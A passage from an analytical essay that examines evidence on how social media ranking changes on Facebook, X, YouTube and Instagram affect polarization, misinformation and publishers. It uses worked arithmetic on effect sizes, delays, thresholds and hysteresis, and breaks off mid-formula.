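Pooling the five rankings, Stray and colleagues found that they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person in the middle of a line of 100 by about one place. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The paper gives the total sample as 9,386, although the groups in its table add up to 9,709.

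Stray and colleagues compare this 1.5-degree reduction to undoing about two and a half years of rising polarization. The comparison uses the long-run trend fairly, but it makes a small effect sound large. Boxell and colleagues put the American gap at 56.3 degrees in 2020, so the reduction would close less than 3% of it.

The effect is also close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. By the formula above, a single survey would need about 21,500 people in each group to find an effect of 0.027 reliably. Repeated surveys made this experiment more sensitive, but only 3,739 responses came from the final wave. The polarization result was significant at the 5% level. If the ten main outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

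All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the rankings share one control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide. If the control group happened to become unusually hostile, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarization. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, which is stronger evidence against chance.

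The rankings reduced time spent by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking was not maximising time spent. The rankings also raised trust in other people by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. They did not significantly change well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

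Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that participants didn't follow. The ranking that moved insults down reduced polarization almost as much as Add News, without significantly worsening users' experience.

### What happens when only a few feeds change

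These experiments measure how a different feed affects one reader while almost everything else stays the same. A platform-wide change also affects what there is to read. The table uses an invented example to show how much this can matter. It gives the number of hostile posts in every 100 that a person sees.

| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers post as before | 10 | 12 |
| Publishers have adapted | 15 | 18 |

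A trial before the launch measures an increase of two, from 10 under the old ranking to 12 under the new one. A holdout test after publishers have adapted measures an increase of three, from 15 to 18. The full effect of the change, including the publishers' adaptation, is an increase of eight, from 10 to 18. Both tests are correctly designed, but each measures less than half of that effect.

Effects also spread between friends. If a new ranking makes one person share angrier posts, friends in the control group see them, and the two groups become more alike. Stray and colleagues expect a full launch of their rankings to reduce polarization by more than their trial did, because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts and creators would adapt, but they couldn't test this. In the Bluesky experiment, people who saw much more outrage did not change what they posted, so it offers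 no support for a quick effect of this kind among ordinary users, and it provides little evidence about parties and publishers.

Trials may also be too short. When Facebook gave people a semi-chronological feed in an earlier experiment, their time on the platform was down only 3% after ten days but still falling when the experiment ended. The 20% fall in 2020 was an average over three months. Opinions could shift more slowly than habits. Milli and colleagues point out that years of ranking also influence which accounts people follow, so a chronological feed still partly reflects the old ranking. An experiment that switched X's ranked feed on and off found evidence of this.

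Averages can hide larger effects on some people. An average change of 1% could be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. The browser extensions did not work on phones, where most people use social media, so participants in those experiments still saw the normal ranking part of the time.

### Why a gap in the evidence is not a large effect

None of this shows that a large effect exists. In the example, the trial before launch would measure an increase of two whatever publishers did later. If they did not adapt, two would be the full effect. If they wrote a fifth fewer hostile posts in response, the new ranking would show 9.6 per 100, slightly fewer than before the change. A helpful response is possible, since the German newspapers posted more substantive political news after Facebook's earlier changes.

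The argument about missing effects applies equally to the experiments that found benefits, so it is inconsistent to use it only to explain away unwelcome results. The claim that the 2018 change polarized whole countries through publishers and parties requires separate evidence that these groups changed what they posted and that the new posts changed readers' attitudes. The evidence that they changed their posts is mixed, and the experiments suggest that the effect on each reader's attitudes is real but small.

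There is little evidence so far that effects grow steadily with time. Seeing fewer hostile posts on X for a week increased people's warmth towards the other party by 2.1 degrees, while six months of the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5. The two studies used different rankings, participants and measures, so this is only a rough comparison.

A platform could measure society-wide effects by randomly choosing whole countries, rather than individual users, to receive a new ranking first. Local publishers, parties and friends would adapt together, and the comparison would include their response. But such a trial would have few units, because each country counts once regardless of population. With ten countries in each group, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 1.25 times the usual variation between countries in how opinion changes. Randomising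 cities or regions would provide more units but would miss changes by national parties and newspapers.

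## Does undoing a ranking change undo its effects?

Platforms sometimes reverse a ranking change, giving researchers a second chance to measure its effects. When Facebook introduced MSI, Italy was about to vote and Donald Trump had been president for a year, and either could help explain a rise in extreme views. A reversal happens amid different events. If an outcome rises when the ranking changes and falls when the company changes it back, any other explanation has to account for both the rise and the fall.

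If an outcome doesn't fall after a ranking change is undone, the result is harder to interpret. The change may never have affected the outcome, or its effect may have persisted after the change was undone, which is called hysteresis. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure how the outcome responds both when the change is introduced and when it is undone.

### Switching X's ranked feed on and off

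*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned American X users to either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. X already let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

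Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using X's default ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore turned ranking on for some people who had been using the chronological feed, and off for some who had been using the ranked one.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the ranking on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
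| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime. The share of people who called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%, although the margin of error for the increase is wide (0.8 to 10.2 points).

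Switching the ranking on had a significant effect and switching it off did not, but that alone doesn't prove that the two effects differ. A small sample could hide an effect, though the group that had the ranking switched off was three times larger than the other. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the ranking on moved people 0.124 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off moved them 0.017 in the same direction. If the effects were equal and opposite, the two numbers would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, and the published significance levels imply a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so the asymmetry is probably real. By the same reckoning, seven weeks without the ranking undid at most about a quarter of what seven weeks with it had done.

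Neither turning the ranking on nor turning it off changed party identification, affective polarization or well-being. The combined estimate for partisanship and affective polarization was −0.004 standard deviations when the ranking was turned on and 0.002 when it was turned off. X's ranking seems to have changed some people's views on that summer's issues without making them like the other side any less.

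### Why the effect might last

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked one. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27% versus 22%) and more conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%). People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and would keep seeing those activists' posts even if they later went back to the chronological feed.

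The researchers could check part of this because the extension captured both feeds for each person. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the ranking contained 9 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had kept the chronological feed throughout. There was no such difference before the experiment. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because only 599 people across all the groups ran the extension at the end, and 9 points is a large difference to result from a 3.7-point rise in the share of people following any conservative account.

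The main weakness is that nobody in the experiment had the ranking switched on and then off again. The people who lost the ranked feed were different from those who gained it and had different habits to begin with. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after reweighting the groups to match on these characteristics. They acknowledge that reweighting can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to turn a ranking off and to react differently to one. The University of St. Gallen's press release about the experiment, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), states that the followed accounts explain the asymmetry, while the paper more fairly claims only that they help to explain it.

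Followed accounts may not fully explain why the effects persisted. The ranked feed also contains posts by strangers, which disappear as soon as someone switches it off. If those posts had been changing opinions, and opinions faded quickly without them, switching off should have produced a partial reversal. So either most of the persuasion comes from accounts people follow, or opinions last longer than seven weeks once formed. The second would also be hysteresis, but in people's opinions rather than in their lists of accounts. An experiment that switched the ranked feed on and then off for the same people, and tracked them for a year, could distinguish the two explanations.

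Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support for the first possibility, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which deactivating Facebook did reduce political polarization.

The result also affects how to interpret the trials around the 2020 election, whose participants had been using ranked feeds for years. Giving some of them a chronological feed corresponds to switching X's ranking off, which had no political effect either. Those trials therefore can't rule out that ranking changed people's views when they first started using ranked feeds. This argument doesn't support a large effect on affective polarization, though, because switching X's ranking on didn't change it.

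Finally, the experiment covered only one platform under one owner. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

### Facebook takes back some of its points

Switching off a whole feed is a crude way to reverse a ranking change. Facebook came closer to undoing the 2018 change when it cut back particular parts of the MSI formula.

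Facebook started with the angry reaction, which was originally worth five points. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a critique of the Washington Post's reporting on the leaked documents, describes the sequence. Facebook reduced the reaction to four points in 2018 and in 2019 began to demote posts that drew an unusual amount of anger. After the cut to 1.5 points that Metz reported, the reaction was worth nothing by the end of 2020. At that point, "haha" and "wow" were worth 1.5 points, and "love" and "sad" were worth 2.

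In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, though this was only a correlation. Some staff argued that anger is a core human emotion and can feed protest movements against corrupt governments, so penalizing it would limit some posts that deserved to spread.

The final cut, which set the weight to zero, is more informative. The Washington Post reported that people then saw less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before. Zuckerberg had been unwilling to accept a material loss of MSI to reduce harm, but this change apparently didn't reduce activity.

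This cut had so little downside because angry was the least used of the emoji and comments counted for far more. The invented school dispute from earlier had 20 likes, 10 reactions and 10 significant comments. If all the reactions were angry, setting their weight to zero would lower its score from 370 to 320, still twice the holiday photo's 160. The cut matters mainly for posts that make people angry but draw few comments.

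In spring 2020, Facebook removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts. This should have mattered more than any change to the emoji, but the size of its effect isn't public.

These cuts suggest that the ranking's choice of posts responds quickly when the weights change back, as we would expect, since the ranking depends on the current formula. Facebook's tests on users could not measure whether publishers and parties that had learned to provoke people went back to their old style. Someone would have to measure the tone of party posts after the 2020 cuts, as Batorski did for the years around 2018, but the cuts were so spread out that it would be hard to know when to look for a change.

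### The emergency ranking of November 2020

Facebook changed its ranking much more abruptly after the November 2020 presidential election, when it introduced temporary measures against false claims of voter fraud. One gave more weight to "news ecosystem quality", an internal score for publishers.

Talaga and colleagues cite a study of this measure that used the desktop browsing of 1.3 million Americans. Daily visits to low-quality publishers fell, but a few weeks of demotion hardly changed their monthly traffic. The effect may have been too brief to show up in monthly figures, or readers who wanted these sites may have found them without Facebook.

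The emergency measures also make the best-known trial of Facebook's feed harder to interpret, because it was running at the time. Guess and colleagues had found that people with a chronological feed saw 70% more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the normal ranked feed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the ranked feed wasn't normal for much of the trial. They estimated that the emergency measures had cut the misinformation in it by about a quarter. Readers of the original paper could therefore overestimate how well Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

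Guess and colleagues stood by their findings in a published reply. Random assignment makes their comparison valid for the ranking Facebook was using that autumn, but the objection is about whether the findings hold at other times.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures explain part of the 70% difference. To explain all of it, they would have had to cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 41% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.7). If they cut it by a quarter, the chronological feed still had about 28% more than the everyday ranking would have shown (1.7 × 0.75 = 1.275). This is only an indication, because the two teams measured misinformation differently, but the critique seems to reduce the original result rather than overturn it.

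The critique is less damaging to the finding that political attitudes didn't change. If anything, the emergency measures widened the gap between the two groups in how much untrustworthy content they saw, and their attitudes still didn't diverge. The critique does raise a general problem for this kind of research, because a company can alter the control condition during an experiment.

### YouTube demotes borderline videos

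YouTube's 2019 change lasted longer, and people outside the company tracked it. In January that year, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those claiming that the Earth is flat. The videos would stay on the site, and viewers could still search for them or subscribe to the channels that made them. YouTube later reported a 70% drop in Americans' viewing of borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

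Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) tested this in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. They trained a classifier to recognise conspiracy videos, then tracked what YouTube recommended next to viewers of more than a thousand popular news and information channels. Conspiracy videos became much rarer among the recommendations in the first months of 2019, reaching a low point around May. They then became more common again, but in early 2020 were still about 40% less common than when the announcement was made.

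The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because YouTube counted minutes watched and the researchers counted recommendations. If recommendations fell by 40% and each remaining one led to half as much viewing, total viewing would fall by 70% (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The researchers also collected recommendations without logging in, so they couldn't see what YouTube recommended to people with a history of watching conspiracy videos, who matter most here. YouTube could see those recommendations, but outsiders can't verify its figure or how it defined "borderline".

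The partial recovery may have happened because uploaders learned to make videos that the demotion system missed, or because YouTube relaxed the system. In either case, a measurement in May 2019 would have overstated the lasting effect of the change.

Demoted videos can also spread through links on other sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021) fitted interrupted time series to the sharing of YouTube links on Twitter and Reddit over the eight months around the announcement. Sharing began to decline on both sites for conspiracy videos that YouTube was known to be recommending less. The sharing of mainstream news videos trended upwards, so people hadn't stopped posting YouTube links altogether.

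But for a larger set of videos, from channels that specialised in conspiracies, sharing didn't change significantly on Twitter and jumped on Reddit. The channels or their fans may have been making up for the lost recommendations, although the data can't show why people posted the links. So a platform can reverse its promotion of a video within months, but the audience it helped to build can keep sharing such videos elsewhere.

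### Meta turns politics down, then up again

Meta's treatment of political content is the largest reversal on record. From February 2021, the company reduced news and politics in Facebook feeds in stages. On 7 January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, it announced that it would reverse this policy and also relaxed its moderation rules.

By the second half of 2023, posts by the 40 American news organisations that Talaga and colleagues followed averaged only 520 reactions. The average was 633 from April to December 2024, then nearly doubled to 1,193, the clearest single increase since the policy began. That increase of 560 recovered about 60% of the 918-reaction drop from the pre-pandemic average of 1,551 to 633.

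Most of the effect seems to have disappeared within weeks of the policy's end, but the timing is uncertain. The upturn most likely came on 9 December 2024, four weeks before the announcement, but could plausibly have come at any time from 11 November to 12 January. The election was on 5 November, and reactions to news had also jumped around the elections of 2016 and 2020. The data end on 13 February 2025, so the evidence for a recovery covers only about nine weeks, around the start of an eventful presidency. Talaga and colleagues regard the rebound as evidence that the ranking had caused the earlier decline. It does support that conclusion, but the support would be stronger if the rebound had come in a quiet year.

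The recovery was also uneven. Before 2021, low-quality outlets had usually drawn the most reactions per post, particularly around elections. Meta's policy affected them most, and during the years of demotion, reactions to outlets of all three quality levels fell to about the same low level. When reactions rose again, low-quality and medium-quality outlets gained and high-quality ones did not. This could be hysteresis, if readers of high-quality outlets had got used to finding them elsewhere, but it could also be the usual pattern of an election season or a result of the looser moderation that began at the same time. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right.

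Zaman and colleagues collected posts from pages and groups that American users followed, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the same policy. They estimated that the 2021 change reduced the number of political posts by only 0.4% to 0.6% and did not significantly alter their share of all posts. They concluded that it probably had a negligible effect on how much politics people felt they were seeing.

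Both sets of numbers can be right, because Talaga and colleagues counted reactions to each post, while Zaman and colleagues counted the posts. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 political posts a month before the policy and 995 after it. If reactions per post fall from 2,397 to 520, as the average did under the policy, its total reactions drop from about 2.4 million to about 0.5 million, even though it publishes almost as many posts.

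In their interpretation, Zaman and colleagues mistakenly treat posts on pages as if they were posts in feeds, as with the 2018 change. Even the tiny fall in political posts may have little to do with Meta, since pages would probably have posted somewhat less about politics after the 2020 election anyway.

Together, the two studies show that news organisations kept posting after losing about three quarters of their reactions. A social media post takes little work once the article exists, so they had no strong reason to stop. Facebook therefore still had their posts to promote when the policy ended, and reactions could recover quickly. A publisher that had closed its Facebook operation, or gone out of business, could not have come back in nine weeks. Publishers may still have changed what they wrote. Shen found such a change when comparing online and print headlines around July 2022, but nobody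 has yet repeated that comparison for January 2025.

### Australia makes the feed a choice

Companies have so far decided when to reverse a ranking change, but Australia's Parliament has now voted to give users a say in that decision. The government published a draft of its Digital Duty of Care law in September 2026, and the bill passed on 25 November by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). The opposition leader has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

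Under the "My Feed, My Way" part of the Australian government's plan, platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed uses personalised recommendations. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a switch to turn off algorithmic feeds, which platforms must keep easy to find. The law takes effect in a year, and companies that breach the wider duty face fines of up to 5% of their global revenue.

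"Turning off the algorithm" may be misleading. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) points out that the alternative feed limits which accounts supply the posts, but not necessarily how the platform orders them. An Instagram feed of followed accounts, ranked by predicted comments, might qualify. The government is still consulting on the rules that will decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work.

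The effect also depends a lot on what happens to people who ignore the notification. Communications minister Anika Wells said in September that the algorithm would not become opt-in by default, according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*. If ranking stays on unless people decline it, most will probably keep it. Three quarters of the X users in the 2023 experiment were on the default feed, even though they could switch with one tap.

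Platforms also object to chronological feeds. Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on such a feed and that satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said the feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers".

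Mosseri's "as much as 50%" is presumably the worst case, so it could be accurate for some users and still be a poor guide to the average. In the 2020 trial, time spent on Instagram fell by an average of only 10%. On X in 2023, switching the ranking off lowered an index of engagement by a statistically insignificant 0.06 standard deviations. But engagement isn't the same as time, and Instagram in 2026 recommends far more posts by strangers than it did in 2020, so people who give up the recommendations now lose more.

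Constantin replies that the law's supporters want lower engagement. That is a good answer to the claim about engagement but not to the one about satisfaction. If people enjoy the chronological feed less, that is a real drawback, as is the additional content from untrustworthy sources that the 2020 trial found in it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that platforms have long said that users claim to prefer an unranked feed and then use it less. People might use it less because it is worse or because it wastes less of their time, and only surveys of people who have tried both feeds can show which is true.

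Constantin's reply to the point about brands is more relevant to hysteresis. She argues that professional accounts post so often because ranked feeds rewarded them for it, and that removing the ranking "does not remove the behaviour it trained". She gives no data, and a chronological feed also rewards frequent posting because it puts the newest post at the top. But if she is right about how the habit began, a user who switches off the ranking in 2027 will still see posts that professional accounts make partly because ranked feeds rewarded frequent posting.

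The X experiment suggests something similar about the accounts people follow. Australians who have used Instagram or X for ten years will still follow the accounts that recommendations led them to, so their politics may not change much when they opt out. Someone who opens an account after the law takes effect and chooses the unranked feed on the first day will never have had those recommendations. Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because new users are younger and people who opt out are unusual. But platforms have to send the notifications anyway, and if the rules required them to send these in random order over several months, researchers could compare people who had received the notification with people still waiting for it.

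## How does a sudden ranking change spread through society over time?

A new ranking can reorder a feed the moment someone opens the app. Publishers take longer to notice what now works, and readers take longer still to change their minds, if they do. A sharp change in the objective can therefore produce a slow change in society. A small change in ranking can also set off a sudden shift if people or publishers react to each other. Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows how both can happen.

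### Why a jump can look like a trend

Suppose that a ranking change would eventually raise some outcome, such as the share of hostile posts, by an amount Δ. If people and publishers adjust by closing a constant fraction of the remaining gap each month, the effect after t months is:

effect = Δ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The time constant τ (tau) determines how quickly the effect appears. If τ is six months, 15% of the effect appears after one month, 63% after six and 95% after eighteen. A monthly chart would show a steady climb for a year and a half without a jump, and only the bend at the start of the climb would mark the launch date.

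This kind of delay is a standard assumption in research on "performative prediction", the study of predictions that change what they predict. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, introduced a version in which people's response to a new model also depends on how they were behaving before. The reason given in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) is that a population is unlikely to "immediately snap" to new behaviour. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the example of music platforms, where what people listen to depends on the whole history of recommendations.

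Brown and colleagues also let different groups respond at different speeds. A party's social media team might adapt in weeks, while its voters might take years. If half the effect comes from a group with a τ of one month and half from a group with a τ of 24 months, 34% of the total effect appears after one month, 61% after six and 76% after eighteen. On a chart, this would be easy to mistake for a small step on top of an unrelated trend.

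Delays can also follow one another, because readers can't respond to angrier headlines until publishers have written them. If publishers and readers each have a τ of six months, the effect on readers is:

effect = Δ × (1 − (1 + t/τ) × e^(−t/τ))

| Months since the change | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One delay | 15% | 39% | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| Two delays in a row | 1% | 9% | 26% | 59% | 80% |

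With two delays, even the bend at the launch disappears, because the curve starts out flat.

Delays also cause methods that search for the date of a change to place it too late. In a series that runs for 18 months on either side of a launch, with one delay of six months, the best-fitting single break comes about three months after the launch. Talaga and colleagues put their most likely break more than two months after Facebook announced MSI, although a staged release could also explain the gap.

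The effect in Italy may have begun immediately but been too small to detect until the third month. Germano and colleagues had about 2,200 interviews a month, so their monthly estimate of the overall share of non-moderates had a standard error of about one percentage point. If the true effect was 4.6 points and τ was six months, only 0.7 points would have appeared in the first month, which is less than the standard error.

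τ is hard to estimate from published results. For example, Zaman and colleagues found that the political share of page posts rose after the MSI launch, but many combinations of Δ and τ would fit that rise, and elections may have contributed to it.

The full effect, Δ, may never appear. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a model's long-run effect by where the population would settle if the model stayed in place permanently, but platforms don't wait that long. If a company replaces a ranking after three months, only 39% of its eventual effect has appeared, and people start adjusting to the new ranking.

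### Twenty small launches or one large one

If a platform makes twenty launches a year and each raises a proxy metric by 0.5%, the metric rises by about 10.5% in total (1.005²⁰ ≈ 1.105). A single launch that raised it by 10.5% would give the same result by the end of the year. In a yearly survey, both would look like the same jump.

Weekly data could distinguish the large launch from the small ones. If the proxy normally varies by 2% from week to week, the large launch shifts it by five times that amount, while each small one shifts it by a quarter of that amount.

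Small launches add up only if most of them push the same way. Twelve increases and eight decreases of 0.5% leave a net rise of only 2%. The best reason to expect launches to add up is that companies keep the changes that do well in A/B tests. If companies always judge those tests by engagement, the launches will tend to increase it.

Ranking can also drift without a new launch, because models learn from behaviour that their own recommendations have influenced. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Moro, 2026) simulated this for restaurants and other food venues in four American metropolitan areas. Under every algorithm, at least a fifth of venues stopped getting visits from the simulated residents, and more than half of that loss came from retraining. More accurate algorithms also increased income segregation. Restaurants have limited seats and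 diners have to travel, so these figures don't carry over to feeds, but the simulation shows that an unchanged objective can have growing effects.

Effects on individual users can differ from effects on the population. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) modelled repeated retraining of a recommender with data from online shops and music streaming. As people followed more recommendations, each person's choices could gradually become more varied, while demand across the population often became more concentrated on popular items. An experiment that measured only the variety in each person's feed would not detect this concentration.

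The amount of content people see matters, as well as how a platform ranks it. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulated a social network with language models as its users. Recommendations increased polarization gradually, taking more than a hundred steps on average to reach the researchers' threshold. But they also exposed users to more content at each step, and the differences shrank when the researchers equalised the number of exposures. So a steady rise in time spent on feeds could have some of the same effect as a new ranking.

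### Four platforms instead of one

People divide their attention between platforms, so society feels only part of a change on any one of them:

jump for society = platform's share of attention × jump on the platform

If four platforms have equal shares of users and each raises the proportion of hostile posts in its feed by eight percentage points, but at different times, the average across all users rises in four steps of two points. If each step takes six months to reach its full effect, the steps merge into something close to a straight line.

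This averaging fails when one platform dominates. Around the time of the MSI launch, Facebook reached 60% of Italians, Instagram 33% and Twitter 23%. If these were the only platforms and attention were proportional to reach, Facebook would have 52% of attention, and an eight-point jump there would add about four points nationally. Reach is a poor measure of attention, but these figures suggest that a change at Facebook mattered more than one elsewhere.

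Averaging across platforms also fails to smooth out a sudden change if the platforms copy each other quickly. If four platforms each make an eight-point jump within the same month, society as a whole experiences an eight-point jump spread over a few weeks. If they copy each other over several years, as they did in moving from followed accounts to posts by strangers, the result is closer to a gradual trend.

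A ranking change on one platform can also affect discussion on others. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* found that during the apparent boost to Elon Musk's posts in February 2023, words from his tweets became more common in posts about him elsewhere. Compared with the week before, the increase was 62% on Facebook and 70% on Instagram, while a 10% increase on Reddit was not statistically significant. Some of this was probably coverage of the boost itself, which had become a news story. Still, people who never opened Twitter encountered some of the boost's effects, so a platform's share of attention can understate its influence.

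### Thresholds

Delay, accumulation and averaging all smooth things out. Thresholds do the opposite.

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, give a clear mathematical example. Everyone has an opinion x between −1 and 1, and a platform tries to pull them all towards 1 by showing everyone the same recommendation, u. In each round, people move partly towards their neighbours' opinions and partly towards what they accept of the recommendation:

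accepted influence = u × e^(−α(u − x)²)

The parameter α sets how readily people dismiss a recommendation that is far from their own view. When α is 4, the whole group can settle on only one opinion if u is below a threshold of 0.7835. Above that threshold, there are two stable opinions, and the group's starting point determines which one it reaches.

Their equation gives a sharp threshold for a group that starts out neutral, at 0. A recommendation of 0.78 eventually brings everyone to 0.78, but a recommendation of 0.80 leaves them at about 0.14 because they find it slightly too extreme and mostly ignore it. Raising the recommendation by 0.02 therefore lowers the final opinion by about 0.64, when the platform wanted to raise it.

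But even when crossing a threshold causes a jump in where people end up, they can take a long time to get there. If neighbours and the recommendation have equal weight, the group takes more than a hundred rounds to come close to 0.78, compared with about ten rounds when the recommendation is 0.5. Anyone watching would see a slow drift rather than a sudden change.

This threshold may also matter little for real feeds, because it depends on the platform showing everyone the same thing. Grünter and colleagues prove that a platform can bring everyone to its target opinion if it tailors each recommendation to the person's current opinion. A second reason is that a feed ranked by engagement has no target opinion.

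*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) models suggestions of new accounts to connect with, as on social media. At each step, every user accepts one suggestion, drops an existing connection at random, and then moves towards their connections' opinions. A parameter β sets how strongly the suggestions favour similar opinions. At β = 1, someone whose opinion is half as far from the user's is about twice as likely to be suggested, and at β = 2 about four times as likely.

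With random suggestions, this simulated population reaches consensus. When suggestions depend mainly on opinions, it splits abruptly into opposing camps once β passes roughly 1. Suggestions based on mutual friends also polarize the population, but only at higher strengths. The model doesn't let people turn down suggestions, an option that would presumably weaken the effect.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied an algorithm that treats users' tastes as fixed even though its recommendations change them. The more the algorithm repeats what has worked instead of trying alternatives, the more it can polarize tastes. Engineers routinely adjust the balance between repeating and experimenting, and outsiders would have no reason to notice.

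Thresholds only partly support the idea that big releases cause big social changes. If a platform raises β past a threshold in twenty small launches, one of them will cross it, and that launch may be no larger than the other nineteen. Society would then change suddenly, but researchers would find no unusual release at that time.

### Publishers that copy each other

Imitation can create a threshold among publishers. In a simple example, ten newspapers have reluctance scores from 1 to 10. Each switches to angrier headlines when the pressure on it reaches its score, and switches back if the pressure falls below that score. The pressure is the reward from the ranking plus a fixed amount for every rival that has switched. The table shows how many newspapers have angrier headlines as the reward rises from 0.9 to 2 and then falls to zero.

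| Reward from the ranking | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Back to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak imitation (0.5 per rival) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Strong imitation (1.2 per rival) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When imitation is weak, newspapers switch one at a time and go back when the reward ends. When imitation is strong, raising the reward from 0.9 to 1 makes the least reluctant newspaper switch, which leads the next to switch, until all ten have. Imitation then keeps them from going back, even without the reward. But if no newspaper had a score of 2 or 3, only the first would switch.

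Real publishers may not imitate each other this strongly. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding* (Yousuf, 2026) compared how 18 news outlets in six countries in Africa and Asia followed four leading foreign outlets in covering wars and climate conferences. Outlets that relied more on news agency copy published sooner after the leaders did. That could look like imitation, but they may only have been printing the same agency reports. Yousuf's simulation could not separate dependence on agencies from deliberate copying. Similarly, if ten newspapers turn angrier after a ranking change, they may all be responding to the ranking rather than to each other.

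Users and creators can also influence each other. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models users who move towards creators they like and away from those they dislike, while creators adapt to the users they reach. It proves that if every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and neither side adapts too fast, everyone eventually ends up in one group or two opposing ones, and stays there.

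Oddly, showing each user only the most relevant creators can prevent this. With 100 creators and ten shown to each user, ten separate groups can last indefinitely. Lin and colleagues did not establish how fast the groups form, so their proof doesn't show whether the social change would be sudden or gradual.

### Temporary changes with lasting effects

Thresholds can also keep an effect in place after its cause has gone. In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) simulated a legislature with two parties of 50 members who move towards colleagues they mostly agree with and away from the rest. Once the parties had split, they came back together only after intolerance fell well below the level at which they had split.

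Suppose the parties split when intolerance reaches 0.7 and reunite only when it falls to 0.4. A ranking change that raises intolerance from 0.6 to 0.75 will split them, and lowering it back to 0.6 won't reunite them. Macy and colleagues built the model for small groups in which everyone deals with everyone else, so it may describe politicians better than the public.

Audiences can get stuck in a similar way. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, model a recommender that learns quickly from whoever shows up, and users who slowly change how often they visit. Users with niche tastes supply less data, so they can get worse recommendations and visit less, which leaves even less data about them. They start to drift away when the majority's share of users exceeds:

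p* = r ÷ (r + s)

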